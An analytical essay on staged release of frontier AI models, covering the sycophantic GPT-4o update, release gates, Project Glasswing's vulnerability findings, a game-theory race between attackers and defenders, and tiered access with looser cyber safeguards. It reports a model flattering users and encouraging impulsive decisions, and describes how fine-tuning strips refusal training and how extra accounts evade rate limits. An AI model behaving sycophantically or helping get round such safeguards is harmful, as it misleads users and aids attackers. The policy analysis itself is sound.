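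A random 1% of the public would include some real attackers, which makes it a better test of misuse but also gives them access to the model. An attacker who opens 100 accounts has a 63% chance of getting at least one into a random 1%. Someone who finds a working attack during the trial also has good reason to keep it secret until the full release. Jones and colleagues acknowledge that attackers may adapt their requests to the model, and their forecasts did not cover this. So seeing little misuse in a 1% rollout isn't strong evidence that few people will misuse the model later.

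The company also learns less about ordinary use if the first 1% of users are not chosen at random. If it starts with users of one product, as in Google's example, the test group includes only people who chose that product. If it starts in one country, it learns little about how its filters work in other languages.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

A small trial can also miss a common problem that affects ordinary users. On April 24 and 25, 2025, OpenAI rolled out an update to GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT. The updated model was sycophantic. It flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

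OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company tested the update before launch. OpenAI ran automated evaluations, checked for dangerous uses and had experienced staff talk to the model. It also ran an A/B test, in which a small number of users tried the new version while the company tracked their reactions. The evaluations generally looked good, and the users seemed to like the model. Some of these staff thought its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no evaluation for sycophancy that could have confirmed this. It launched the update because of the users' positive reactions, and later said this was the wrong decision.

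The A/B test was badly suited to catching this fault because it judged the model partly by users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and the update had added a training reward based on the same kind of ratings. OpenAI believes that this reward and other changes in the update weakened the main reward, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. A bigger A/B test would probably have produced the same result with more precision.

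After the launch, OpenAI monitored usage and feedback for two days, and by Sunday, April 27, it was clear that something was wrong. It changed the system prompt that night to reduce the damage. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours and could not undo anything people had already done on the new version's advice.

If OpenAI had held the update at 5% of users over that weekend, perhaps 25 million weekly users would have received it instead of 500 million. It is unclear whether their complaints would have outweighed the good scores, since the company had already dismissed one warning.

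OpenAI promised to treat problems with a model's behaviour as grounds for blocking a launch, even when A/B results look good, and to add tests for sycophancy. It also planned to give some models first to volunteers who want to send direct feedback. These volunteers won't be typical users, but they can describe what bothers them, which they can't do with a thumbs-up button.

### Dates, measurements and judgment

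The GPT-4o launch shows why the kind of gate a company uses matters. The measurements supported going ahead and the people with doubts were right, but deciding to trust the measurements was also a judgment.

The simplest gate is a date. The makers of Heron could promise to release the model to everyone 14 days after the trial starts. Anybody can check whether they kept the promise, and other companies can plan around it. Anthropic is trying a date gate on internal use. It will wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to help develop the next one, according to *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026). Amodei has proposed a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days for significantly more powerful models.

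A company that widens access on a fixed date may do so before it has found and fixed the problems, or before the trial has run long enough to prove anything useful. To be 95% confident that a given kind of failure happens less than once in a million sessions, Heron's makers need 3 million sessions without one, which would take the 50 organisations 60 days. If one such failure occurred, they would need about 4.7 million sessions in total, which would take 95 days.

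Alternatively, a company can widen access when a measurement reaches a set level, however long that takes. Amodei wants the law to include something like this, "blocking the training or deployment of models that reach certain capability thresholds" unless safety and security improve to match (Ortutay, 2026, *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*). Wan and colleagues found that seven of the 13 developers disclosed thresholds for deciding when a risk is too high to release a model, or high enough to need extra checks.

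Outsiders can check whether a model met a measured condition for wider release only if the company publishes the measure, the required level and the result, and preferably lets someone else repeat the test. Only four of the 13 developers tested their models for risks before release and reported the results at launch. Outside auditors can run less precise versions of some tests if they have access to the new model. When OpenAI replayed conversations from the public WildChat collection instead of its own recent traffic, the average error rose only from a factor of 1.75 to 2.44.

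A company can also pass a measured gate by repeating the trial until one shows no failures. Suppose Heron fails often enough that a trial has only a 5% chance of showing none. After each failed trial, the company makes a small fix that doesn't help and runs another. Over ten trials, the chance that at least one shows no failures is about 40%. Outsiders therefore need to know about the failed trials as well as the successful one.

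Gates based on judgment leave the decision to people. Google's launch committee works this way, as far as outsiders can tell. OpenAI also relied on judgment when it released GPT-2, listing the factors it considered but no numerical thresholds. People can consider problems that nobody thought to measure, such as a model that seems slightly off. But they usually work for the company that wants to launch, and outsiders can't tell whether they applied the same standard as last time.

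A company can combine the three by setting a minimum wait, requiring a test that outsiders can repeat, and letting its staff hold the model back if something still worries them. The staff should not be able to waive the test, because the decision to widen the release would then depend on judgment again. This arrangement would have given the doubters at OpenAI a way to stop the GPT-4o update, but only if the company had been willing to listen to them.

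### Anthropic's pause on general release

In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) announced two delays that are easy to confuse. Anthropic put off training its next model by at least six weeks. Separately, it had recently paused the general release of new frontier models until it could improve its misuse classifiers, the filters that detect and block harmful requests. Johnson's article presents the six weeks as a delay to a public release. The headline of Nolan's article also mentions release, but the text describes a delay to training.

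The two delays end under different conditions. The training delay lasts until January at the earliest, and longer if Anthropic is not satisfied with its progress on safety and security. The release pause depends on the filters, which Amodei says "were not yet at the standard that we believe more capable models require". In the passage that Johnson quotes, he gives no date for the pause to end.

That passage doesn't define the standard. Anthropic could mean that the filters must block a certain share of harmful requests, block fewer harmless ones, or withstand skilled attackers for a certain time. The standard also depends on the model, since a filter good enough for Fable 5 might not be good enough for a successor that can do more damage when someone gets past it. Although filters are easy to measure, the decision to widen access is in practice a judgment, because Anthropic both sets the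 standard and decides when it has met it.

An outsider therefore could not tell when Anthropic meets the condition. If the company releases a new frontier model to the public, either it considers the filters good enough or it has changed its mind about what it needs. Outsiders could also find it hard to tell whether Anthropic had broken the pause. The company launched Fable 5.2 that same month, and the passage does not define which later models would count as new frontier models. A cheaper model that only matches an existing one might not count. As worded, the pause also covers only general release, so Anthropic could still give new models to selected partners.

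The pause may still be sincere. Amodei wrote that Anthropic had pushed back some launches and described such delays as costly. But a reputation for caution can be worth money. Nolan reported that Anthropic's shares rose by about 7% when the market opened after the announcement, though the report focused on the training delay and the rise could have had other causes.

Anthropic could make the condition checkable without revealing how its filters work. When it brought Fable 5 back, it reported how often the new filter blocked the technique behind the shutdown. For the next model, it could announce a target block rate and a limit on false alarms in advance, then have an outside group test the filters on attacks their builders had not seen. Johnson reports that METR, SecureBio and Accenture already have evaluators inside Anthropic with access similar to an employee's. They could check whether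 the filters met both standards.

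## Giving defenders access before attackers

A company may want to hold a model back even after it finishes testing. A model that is good at finding software flaws helps attackers exploit them and defenders fix them, and the company can choose which group gets it first. The pre-release window is the time when defenders have the model and attackers don't.

Defenders need early access because fixing a flaw takes more steps than using it to attack. Suppose a program that hospitals use to share scans has a flaw. An attacker has to find it and write an exploit, which is code that uses the flaw to break in. The program's maker has to find the flaw, write a patch, check that the patch breaks nothing else, and publish it. Each hospital then has to install the patch, and until it does, the attacker can still break in. Publishing the patch also helps attackers find the flaw, because they can compare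 the old program with the new one.

Security researchers have long given defenders a head start by reporting flaws privately to the software's maker and typically waiting 90 days before publishing them. *The Oracle's Gambit* (Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) argues that AI is undermining this arrangement. An attacker with a good model can find the same flaw independently during the 90 days. Attackers can also turn a published patch into an exploit in hours, which used to take days or weeks. Giving defenders the newest model first could restore some of their head start.

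### Project Glasswing

Anthropic offered selected defenders early access to Claude Mythos Preview through Project Glasswing, starting on April 7, 2026. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* lists eleven outside launch partners. Four of them (Microsoft, Apple, Google and the Linux Foundation) make or support widely used operating systems. The others are the chip companies NVIDIA and Broadcom, the security companies CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks, the network equipment maker Cisco, Amazon's cloud business and the bank JPMorganChase. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access. Anthropic committed up to $100 million in usage credits, which would average about $2 million for each of the first 50 or so organisations, and pledged $4 million to open-source security groups.

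Anthropic had no plan to make Mythos Preview generally available, so in later stages it added more partners and, eventually, other models. On June 2 it added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries, including suppliers of power, water and health care. Anthropic said in *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) that, for most partners, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. In October the company merged Glasswing with its verification programme for security professionals, creating three tiers of access (Todd, 2026, *Anthropic Widens Access to Bug-Hunting AI. Remediating Is Still the Hard Part*).

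Mythos Preview's early finds included a flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, that let anyone crash a server by sending it a few pieces of data. Willison looked up the fix in OpenBSD's public records and found that the surrounding code was 27 years old. The model could also help people who knew little about hacking. Anthropic engineers with no security training asked it to work overnight on finding ways to take over a computer remotely, and had complete, working exploits by morning, according to InfoQ's *Anthropic Releases Claude Mythos Preview with Cybersecurity Capabilities but Withholds Public Access*.

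Mozilla published the clearest results of any partner. It had already used Claude Opus 4.6 to find 22 security bugs, which it fixed in Firefox 148. It then found 271 more with an early version of Mythos Preview and fixed them in Firefox 150, according to the Mozilla post quoted in Schneier's *Claude Mythos Has Found 271 Zero-Days in Firefox* (2026). Mozilla had not seen any bugs that an elite human researcher couldn't have found, but The Next Web's *Mozilla patched 271 Firefox bugs found by Anthropic’s Mythos* pointed out that no human team could have found 271 so quickly. Bobby Holley, Firefox's chief technology officer, argued that the number of defects is finite and that defenders can now find them all.

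Defenders will probably need a new head start with each stronger model. Holley's argument implies that a head start could do lasting good by leaving the next model little to attack, but later results make this look optimistic. In October, Anthropic's *Discovering and exploiting vulnerabilities in critical, real-world software with Claude* (2026) described five attacks that a newer, unreleased model had helped to build. One could take over Chrome after a single click, and another could take over a Linux machine without its user doing anything. The others affected Safari, Android and Windows. Google, Apple, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation had all had Mythos Preview since April, but their software still had serious flaws six months later. They may not have searched every part of it with the model, and programmers keep adding new code.

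### Finding flaws faster than people can fix them

Firefox was an easy case because Mozilla writes the code, decides what to fix and updates users' browsers automatically. Much of the world's software depends on open-source projects that volunteers maintain in their spare time, and Glasswing has gone much more slowly with those projects.

Anthropic's progress report *Project Glasswing* (2026) states that by May 22 the company and its partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity. Cloudflare alone had found 400, along with 1,600 less serious bugs. Anthropic had also scanned over 1,000 open-source projects. The model found 23,019 possible flaws and rated 6,202 of them high or critical. Reviewers, mostly from independent security firms, checked 1,752 of those 6,202 and confirmed that 1,587 were real and that 1,094 were of high or critical severity.

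By then, Anthropic had reported 530 serious flaws to the projects' maintainers, who had patched 75 of them. Some maintainers asked Anthropic to slow down because they needed more time to write patches. The company concluded that verifying, reporting and patching flaws had replaced finding them as the limit on security work.

Patrick Garrity, who tracks Glasswing for the security company VulnCheck, has published the most detailed outside counts. Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, calculated that less than 10% of Anthropic's open-source findings had reached a maintainer by September. Among the flaws that both Claude and the maintainers had rated, Claude rated 91.5% high or critical, and the maintainers rated 51.3% that way. By November 2, Anthropic's public ledger listed 37,966 findings, 217 of them marked as fixed. It had gained nearly 12,000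 findings and 15 fixes since September, according to VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026). More than 1,600 findings were duplicates, as Garrity had warned would happen if Anthropic held findings for too long.

The ledger undercounts the repairs. Garrity found 442 published vulnerabilities credited to Anthropic, twice the number marked fixed in the ledger. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says It Fixed More Than 18,000 Internal Security Issues* (2026), the company reported a different total at the end of November of 5,087 vulnerabilities in 680 open-source projects, with confirmed patches for only 629 of the vulnerabilities, or about 12%. KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026) pointed out that none of these counts include what partners such as Microsoft and Cisco find in their own products and patch quietly.

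Organisations seem to fix flaws much faster when they control the software themselves. Companies using a code-scanning product with the public model Opus 4.7 patched more than 2,100 flaws in its first three weeks, which Anthropic attributed to the companies fixing their own code. *When AI leaves the lab* describes a British trial in which nine government organisations spent a month and £13,000 using frontier models to search their systems for flaws. It reports that they repaired every critical weakness and saw no evidence that anyone had exploited the flaws they found. A head start therefore helps most when an organisation can find a flaw, repair it and install the repair without waiting for anyone else.

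Some security experts doubt that Mythos Preview was exceptional. Schneier, in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, denied that it was better than other models at finding vulnerabilities and objected that Anthropic withheld the details needed to check. The maintainers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, confirmed only one of the five vulnerabilities that Mythos reported. But Mozilla's two searches are hard to reconcile with the claim that older models were as good, even if the second search was more thorough. The difference is clearer for attacks, since the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) found that Mythos Preview was the first model to complete both of the institute's simulated network attacks.

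VulnCheck also found that attackers had exploited only two of the 442 published vulnerabilities, and took this as a sign that the danger was exaggerated. But a successful head start would also produce a low number, because defenders would patch flaws before attackers used them, so the count alone doesn't establish that the danger was exaggerated.

### A race in weekly rounds

Landolt and colleagues treat the release of a model as a game in which the AI company moves first. The company chooses a window, measured in weekly rounds, during which defenders have the new model and attackers have only the previous one. A window of zero is an ordinary public release. The company can also choose an embargo, in which nobody gets the new model. An attacker and a defender then race over one or more flaws for 48 rounds, with the attacker trying to cause as much damage as possible.

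In each round, each side attempts one step on one flaw. The attempt succeeds with a probability κ (kappa) that depends on the step and on the model that side is using. A side that fails can try again the next week, so a step takes 1/κ rounds on average. Landolt and colleagues use these weekly success rates for the two most recent models in their study:

| Step | Side | Opus 4.6 | Mythos Preview |
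|---|---|---|---|
| Find the flaw | Both | 0.22 | 0.31 |
| Write an exploit | Attacker | 0.14 | 0.26 |
| Turn a published patch into an exploit | Attacker | 0.17 | 0.29 |
| Write a patch | Defender | 0.24 | 0.31 |
| Test the patch | Defender | 0.29 | 0.37 |

If both sides have Mythos Preview, the attacker needs 1/0.31 + 1/0.26, or about 7.1 rounds, to find a flaw and write an exploit. The defender needs 1/0.31 + 1/0.31 + 1/0.37 + 1, or about 10.2 rounds, to publish a patch. The last term is 1 because publishing a tested patch always takes one round. An attacker with only Opus 4.6 needs 1/0.22 + 1/0.14, or about 11.7 rounds, so the defender has time to finish first.

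| Attacker's model | Defender's model | Exploit ready (average round) | Patch published (average round) | Who is ahead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | GPT-4o | 39.3 | 34.7 | Defender by 4.6 |
| Opus 4.6 | Opus 4.6 | 11.7 | 13.2 | Attacker by 1.5 |
| Mythos Preview | Mythos Preview | 7.1 | 10.2 | Attacker by 3.1 |
| Opus 4.6 | Mythos Preview | 11.7 | 10.2 | Defender by 1.5 |

Landolt and colleagues attribute the attacker's advantage to the defender having more steps to complete, but their own rates suggest this is only part of the explanation. When both sides use the much older GPT-4o, the defender usually publishes first despite the extra steps, because GPT-4o rarely succeeds at writing exploits (a success rate of 0.04). The attacker gains the advantage as models get better at attacking, and the success rate for writing exploits nearly doubled from Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview.

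These are averages, and either side can get lucky. If both sides attempt their next step every week, an attacker with Mythos Preview has an exploit before the patch comes out about 69% of the time. Leaving the attacker with Opus 4.6 for the whole race helps the defender a lot, but the attacker still wins about 45% of the time.

### Slow installation

A published patch doesn't protect a machine until someone installs it. Landolt and colleagues assume that the share of machines with the patch rises steadily until all have it after nine weeks, a period based on an industry figure of about 63 days for software companies to repair a known flaw. In the average race above, the attacker with Opus 4.6 finishes about a week and a half after the defender publishes the patch, when about 17% of machines have it.

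Suppose every step takes its average time, and one week in which the attacker can exploit every machine counts as one unit of damage. If both sides have Mythos Preview, the attacker does about three units of damage before the patch appears and another 4.5 while people install it, or 7.6 in total. With the head start, the total falls to 3.1. If people installed patches in one week instead of nine, the total would fall to 3.6 even without a head start. Faster installation would therefore reduce damage almost as much as early access, and with both, the attacker would be too late to do any damage.

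Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) now wants organisations to patch within hours, according to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026). Some devices will never get the patch. InfoQ quoted a commenter who worried about hundreds of millions of embedded devices (small computers inside other equipment) that owners can't easily upgrade. A longer head start for defenders doesn't help these devices, and publishing the patch may put them at greater risk because attackers can study it.

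### Results of the full model

In the full model, both sides also choose which flaw to work on, and the attacker can build an exploit from a published patch. For the release of Mythos Preview with two flaws, the best pre-release window lowers the paper's measure of how often the attacker strikes by about a fifth, from 0.34 after a public release to 0.27. The best window lasts 24 rounds (168 days) with two flaws and 12 rounds with one.

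In the analysis by Landolt and colleagues, when attackers and defenders always have the same AI model, attacks become more frequent as models improve, from 0.27 with GPT-4o to 0.34 with Mythos Preview. The defender's losses barely change, because it also repairs flaws faster. The researchers call this a Red Queen's race, after the character in *Through the Looking-Glass* who has to run to stay in the same place. Defenders gain mainly from having a better model than attackers, so an embargo, which leaves both sides with the old model, doesn't help them much.

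To test how much the results depended on the estimated rates, the researchers varied those rates at random 150 times for each of four model upgrades. A pre-release window of some length was better than none in 80% to 95% of cases, depending on the upgrade. The share was highest for the upgrade from Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview.

### Where the estimates come from

The weekly success rates are GPT-5.1's estimates, not measurements. The researchers asked the model to play five security experts, such as a malware analyst and a compliance officer, gave each the same benchmark results, and averaged their estimates. The random variation reflects how much the five estimates differed. If GPT-5.1 is wrong about how long it takes to test a patch, all five estimates will probably contain the same error, and the variation won't reveal it.

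At Mythos Preview's rates, a defender who has already found a flaw needs about seven more weeks to publish a patch. Data from Glasswing provide a rough check on this figure. Anthropic reported in May that maintainers took two weeks on average to patch a serious bug, but that average presumably covers only patched bugs, and 455 of the 530 were still open. The typical time could therefore be longer than seven weeks.

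The best window also depends on how much a week of delay costs the AI company. Landolt and colleagues had to choose this value, and they picked 0.05 per week from the range that produces a window between zero and the maximum. On this scale, one week of an exploit working on every machine counts as 1. A 24-week delay therefore costs the company 1.2 and improves the defender's result by 3.48. If a week cost more than about 0.15, a 24-week window would be worse than releasing the model immediately, although a shorter one might still be worthwhile. The 24-week (168-day) window is thus an example of what the method can calculate, and the researchers say they have not identified a precise duration. They also point out that a company weighing its own costs may choose a shorter window than would be best for everyone.

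The model contains at most three flaws, and the defender's success rates don't depend on the number. Glasswing produced tens of thousands of findings for a limited number of maintainers. In the model, going from one flaw to two doubled the best window, so a realistic backlog might require a much longer one. Most flaws might also still be open when the window closes, however long it is.

Finally, the model assumes that no attacker gets early access to the new AI system. Each additional partner increases the risk that one will. Suppose each partner has a one in 1,000 chance per month of letting an attacker use its access, through a bribed employee or a stolen password. Over six months, the chance of at least one leak is about 26% with 50 partners and 70% with 200. Yet Anthropic expects that hundreds of thousands of organisations and individuals will eventually need access to the most advanced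 tools for defence. A programme small enough to make leaks unlikely would leave most of them without access.

### How soon other models caught up

Landolt and colleagues consider only one AI company, so their attacker has to use Opus 4.6 until the window closes. Real attackers can also use models from other companies. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 came out in the same month as Mythos Preview and was not far behind. In one AISI test, the model has to carry out a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, which the institute thinks would take a human expert about 20 hours. Mythos Preview completed it in six of ten attempts and GPT-5.5 in three, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*

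An open-weight model of the same strength is certain to end the defenders' head start, while a rival's hosted model ends it only if attackers can get access to it and past its safeguards. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimated in July that the best open-weight models were four to seven months behind the best closed ones at hacking, compared with six to ten months through most of 2025. The strongest open-weight model AISI had tested, GLM-5.2, performed about as well on short tasks as Opus 4.6, which was four months older, but on long attacks it only matched Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older.

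AISI warned that these figures didn't predict how soon an open model would match Mythos Preview's large jump. For a while the gap looked wide. In a joint test by the British and American institutes in July, Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 scored 32.2%, while leading US models averaged 76.2% (Shen, 2026, *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*).

Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro in November. In AISI's hacking tests (*Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5*, 2026), it performed about as well as Mythos 5, Anthropic's restricted model from June. On a small simulated company network, Kimi completed the whole attack in three of ten attempts and Mythos 5 in two. Ten attempts are too few to say which model is better, and the simulated networks had no human defenders. Kimi never refused, so AISI did not have to break any safeguards, and each successful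 attack cost about $42, according to Martin's *Chinese open-weight AI model matches Anthropic’s Mythos at hacking, UK tests find* (2026).

If Mythos 5 is at least as good at hacking as Mythos Preview, the first Glasswing partners had about seven months before anyone could download a comparable model. That is slightly longer than the 24 weeks Landolt and colleagues calculated, which would have ended on September 22. The 150 organisations that joined in June had five or six months. Anthropic gave the public access to a Mythos-class model after nine weeks, though with safeguards meant to keep attackers from using its hacking abilities.

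Seven months was enough for Mozilla, which needed only weeks, but not for most of the open-source projects. About 88% of the vulnerabilities in Anthropic's November total still had no confirmed patch, and attackers can now search for those flaws with a model that nobody can switch off.

But defenders with access to the newest closed models are ahead again. Two newer OpenAI models have completed AISI's hardest simulated network, which neither Kimi K3.1 Pro nor Mythos 5 managed to complete. The NCSC expects open-weight models to reach that level in 2027. Defenders who keep getting early access get a new head start with each generation of models, while everyone else has to defend against the previous generation.

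### Attacks that needed no new flaws

On November 24, the NCSC reported "a marked rise" since September in cyberattacks that use AI. *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports that attackers combined software that security professionals use to test their clients' defences with cheap open models, or with access to closed models bought from illegal resellers. One such tool, Artex, was reportedly involved in an attack on the European Commission in October. The tools work faster than human attackers, search exhaustively and cost little to run, but they are easy to detect.

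The rise in attacks began before Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro, so the attackers can't have needed a downloadable model as good as Mythos. None of the weaknesses they exploited were new, according to the NCSC, and ordinary good practice would have prevented nearly all the attacks it had seen. Its examples are a forgotten key and an unprotected API, which might once have gone unnoticed for years but can now be found in minutes by an attacker's software.

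Early access to Mythos Preview could have helped some victims find such mistakes before attackers did, as frontier models did for the nine government organisations in the British trial. But most organisations were never going to be Glasswing partners, and patches for browsers and operating systems don't remove a key that someone left in public view. The argument for a head start is strongest for flaws that nobody knows about yet. Those flaws do matter, and Expert Insights' *Frontier AI Models Are An Opportunity For Security Teams* reports that Google disrupted the first attack campaign built on a previously unknown flaw that AI had helped to exploit. But the NCSC's report suggests that, for now, attackers can do plenty of harm without using such flaws.

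The illegal resellers are also a problem for the argument, because they show that attackers can buy access to models even when developers try to control who uses them. A company that relies on a pre-release window has to prevent resellers from selling access to its model.

### Biology and the missing patch

Anthropic expects the same problem to arise in other fields where a model's abilities help both attackers and defenders. Biology is an obvious candidate. Models already outperform PhD-level experts at writing laboratory protocols and solving problems in the lab, according to AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*. The report also estimates that open models generally trail closed ones by four to eight months, so a head start in biology might last about as long as one in software.

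Defenders could finish much less in that time. In January 2020, researchers published the genome of the virus that causes COVID-19, and Moderna designed its vaccine within days. In December, Britain became the first country to authorise a fully tested vaccine. Testing vaccines in people and preparing to make them took most of the eleven months in between, and AI that speeds up the design stage would save very little of that time. In the race model, one of the defender's steps takes 40 weeks, however good the AI is.

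Software defenders can also search the same code that attackers will search, find the same flaw and remove it for good. A biologist who used a new model to work out how a virus could become more dangerous could not make an equivalent repair. People would be just as vulnerable as before, and the work would have produced a description of the threat that someone could steal. Even a vaccine ready in time would protect only against that virus or close relatives, and the attacker could choose another.

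Some biological defences are more like software patches. Companies that make DNA to order can screen orders and refuse dangerous sequences. If a new model can disguise a dangerous sequence so that the screening software misses it, those companies could use early access to find the gap and update their software, perhaps within weeks. Public health laboratories could improve how they detect unusual outbreaks. These measures work against many pathogens, and a few hundred organisations could adopt them without waiting for billions of people to be vaccinated.

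A pre-release window makes sense in biology when defenders have a specific repair of this kind to finish. Otherwise, widening access after seven months would give attackers the same help they would have had without the delay, and the population would be no better protected. The company would then need safeguards that still work after general release, or a reason to keep the model's most dangerous abilities restricted for much longer.

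## Holding back functions, looser safeguards or weights

In the blog post that distinguishes release from deployment, Zach Stein-Perlman tentatively asked AI companies to first release a frontier model without fine-tuning or powerful scaffolding, and to use that period to find and fix problems. Ordinary users could have the strong model from the first day, but couldn't yet do everything with it. Alternatively, companies could give more access early to trusted users, or to so few untrusted users that staff could watch them closely. Stein-Perlman had made the proposal up while writing, considered it less important than most other requests, and invited better suggestions.

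### Fine-tuning and scaffolding

A developer can easily withhold fine-tuning from a hosted model, because it runs on the developer's computers. The main safety reason to withhold it is that it can undo a model's training to refuse dangerous requests. Toh and Jain cite researchers who removed these protections from GPT-4 through OpenAI's fine-tuning service. Others found that fine-tuning on a few malicious examples weakened a model's safety training, and that even harmless data could do so. A clinic that fine-tuned Heron, the hypothetical coding model, on its case notes might therefore unintentionally make it less likely to refuse dangerous requests.

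Scaffolding is harder to withhold because users normally build it themselves. One commenter on Stein-Perlman's post thought a company could probably stop people from using powerful scaffolding, with some difficulty, but wasn't sure how to define such scaffolding. The company's servers receive only a series of requests from a scaffolded agent. A program that has Heron translate a manual in a hundred steps works much like one that has it probe a network.

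Other commenters suggested that a company could hold back its own scaffolding, which might be the best available if the company had trained the model to use it. They also suggested that a company could launch with only a chat window or a monitored API with rate limits.

A rate limit works only if attackers can't easily get more accounts. Suppose a break-in using Heron takes 3,000 messages, and each account can send 100 a day. An attacker with one account needs 30 days, which gives the company time to notice, but an attacker with 30 accounts needs only one day.

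The right limit also depends on the model. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) describes a test in which models try to turn a flaw in Chrome's JavaScript engine into a full attack. With a limit of 300 turns, the general-purpose GPT-5.6 Sol did better than GPT-5.6-Cyber, which OpenAI had trained for security work. With 600 turns the gap narrowed, so a cap on turns would probably hold back some models more than others.

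### Giving users the result without the model

One Anthropic product is more restrictive than a chat window because users can't send the model messages. Since August 21, 2026, customers on Anthropic's Enterprise plans have been able to scan their code with Mythos 5 through a tool called Claude Security. The tool returns a list of flaws, each with its type, a severity rating, a confidence rating and a suggested fix. Customers who want help applying a fix use other models they already have, and a person must approve every patch. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) justifies this design on the grounds that the riskiest behaviour occurs when a malicious user can steer the model directly.

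Users can't get around this restriction with scaffolding, because they can't give Mythos 5 their own tasks. Some risk remains, since anyone can copy an open-source project into their own repository, and a list of its unpatched flaws is useful to an attacker. But the attacker would still have to write the exploit without Mythos 5, and Mythos Preview's large lead over Opus 4.6 in the Firefox experiment was in writing exploits.

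Anthropic applies similar limits to security firms that want to use its models to serve their own customers. According to the *Cyber Verification Program*, a firm can apply to have its staff use Claude and give customers only the finished work. It can also apply to sell a defensive product whose customers can't direct the model or see its raw output. Products that let customers prompt the model are "not yet available", which suggests that Anthropic may allow them later, but it gives no date.

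### OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber

A company can also leave every function on and give some users looser safeguards. OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) describes how the company did this in May, with three levels of access:

| Level | Who could use it | What it allowed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | Anyone | General work, with standard safeguards |
| GPT-5.5 with Trusted Access for Cyber | Verified defenders | Finding and ranking flaws, analysing malware, checking that patches work |
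| GPT-5.5-Cyber (limited preview) | Defenders of critical infrastructure, with stronger verification | Testing defences by attacking them with the owner's permission |

OpenAI vetted applicants before approving them for Trusted Access. From June 1, individuals with access to the most permissive models also had to turn on extra account security, because anyone who stole such an account would get the looser safeguards. Organisations could instead confirm that their staff used phishing-resistant sign-in. Even for verified defenders, the safeguards blocked requests to steal passwords, deploy malware or attack other people's systems.

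OpenAI compared the three levels using a published flaw in React, a popular toolkit for building websites. It asked for a working exploit, which a defender might use to test a patch. Ordinary GPT-5.5 refused and offered safer help, such as a program to detect vulnerable versions. With Trusted Access, the same model built a deliberately vulnerable practice server and an exploit for it. OpenAI then asked for an attack on a live web address. GPT-5.5 with Trusted Access declined, but GPT-5.5-Cyber wrote the attack program and tested it on the practice server.

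The request for the live attack included no evidence that the user had permission to attack that address. At the most permissive level, OpenAI therefore relies heavily on choosing the right users and monitoring what they do. GPT-5.5-Cyber was not meant to be much better at hacking than GPT-5.5, so OpenAI was withholding looser safeguards from the public more than greater hacking ability.

In August, OpenAI reorganised this access into two tiers of its Daybreak security programme. Daybreak Blue offers general-purpose models without the separate filters that screen requests about hacking. Daybreak Red offers models trained for security work. Individuals and organisations can apply for either. OpenAI checks their identity, monitors their use and requires legal statements about what they will do. Since September, individual users have also needed a hardware security key, a small device that proves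 who is signing in.

OpenAI also measured how often its models complete advanced hacking requests, such as bypassing a login or combining several exploits. GPT-5.6 Sol completed 1.5% with its filters on and 2.0% through Daybreak Blue. Removing the filters made little difference because the model itself still refused. In Daybreak Red, GPT-5.5-Cyber completed 57.3% and GPT-5.6-Cyber completed 95.0%. OpenAI can switch filters off for one customer at a time, but loosening the refusal training requires making another model and controlling who gets it.

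GPT-6 Cyber, the newest Daybreak Red model, is also much better at hacking than its predecessors. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Releases GPT-6 Cyber to Approved Defenders and Rates It Critical* (2026) reports that the model, released on November 5, wrote working exploits for 948 known Linux flaws, compared with 166 for GPT-5.6 Sol. On another exploit test it scored 48.5%, up from 32.1% for GPT-5.6-Cyber. OpenAI rates its hacking ability as Critical, a step above GPT-5.6-Cyber's rating. OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Cyber* states that the company trained the model to stay within the scope that researchers set, which matters more when a model rarely refuses.

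OpenAI is releasing GPT-6 Cyber in stages within Daybreak Red. Shao (2026) reported in *OpenAI debuts new cybersecurity-focused AI model amid growing alarm* that only a small number of approved customers would get the model at first. OpenAI plans to extend access to the rest of Daybreak Red, which would still exclude the public.

### Fable and Mythos

Anthropic gives the public and vetted users the same underlying model with different safeguards. It has released three such pairs: Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June, the 5.1 versions in September and the 5.2 versions on November 9. Anthropic invites organisations in security and biomedical research to apply for Mythos 5.2.

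Fable's misuse classifiers cover hacking, biology and chemistry, and attempts to collect its answers to train a rival model. Vetted users get an exemption only for their own field. In June, Anthropic planned to lift the biology and chemistry classifiers for selected biologists but leave the hacking ones on.

When a classifier blocked a request to Fable 5, the weaker Opus 4.8 answered instead and the user received a notice. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* describes a similar arrangement for the current model, in which Opus 4.8 handles requests flagged for hacking and Opus 5 handles those flagged for biology. API customers have to set up this fallback themselves. The fallback still gives harmless users a reasonable answer while limiting attackers to the help an Opus model would give.

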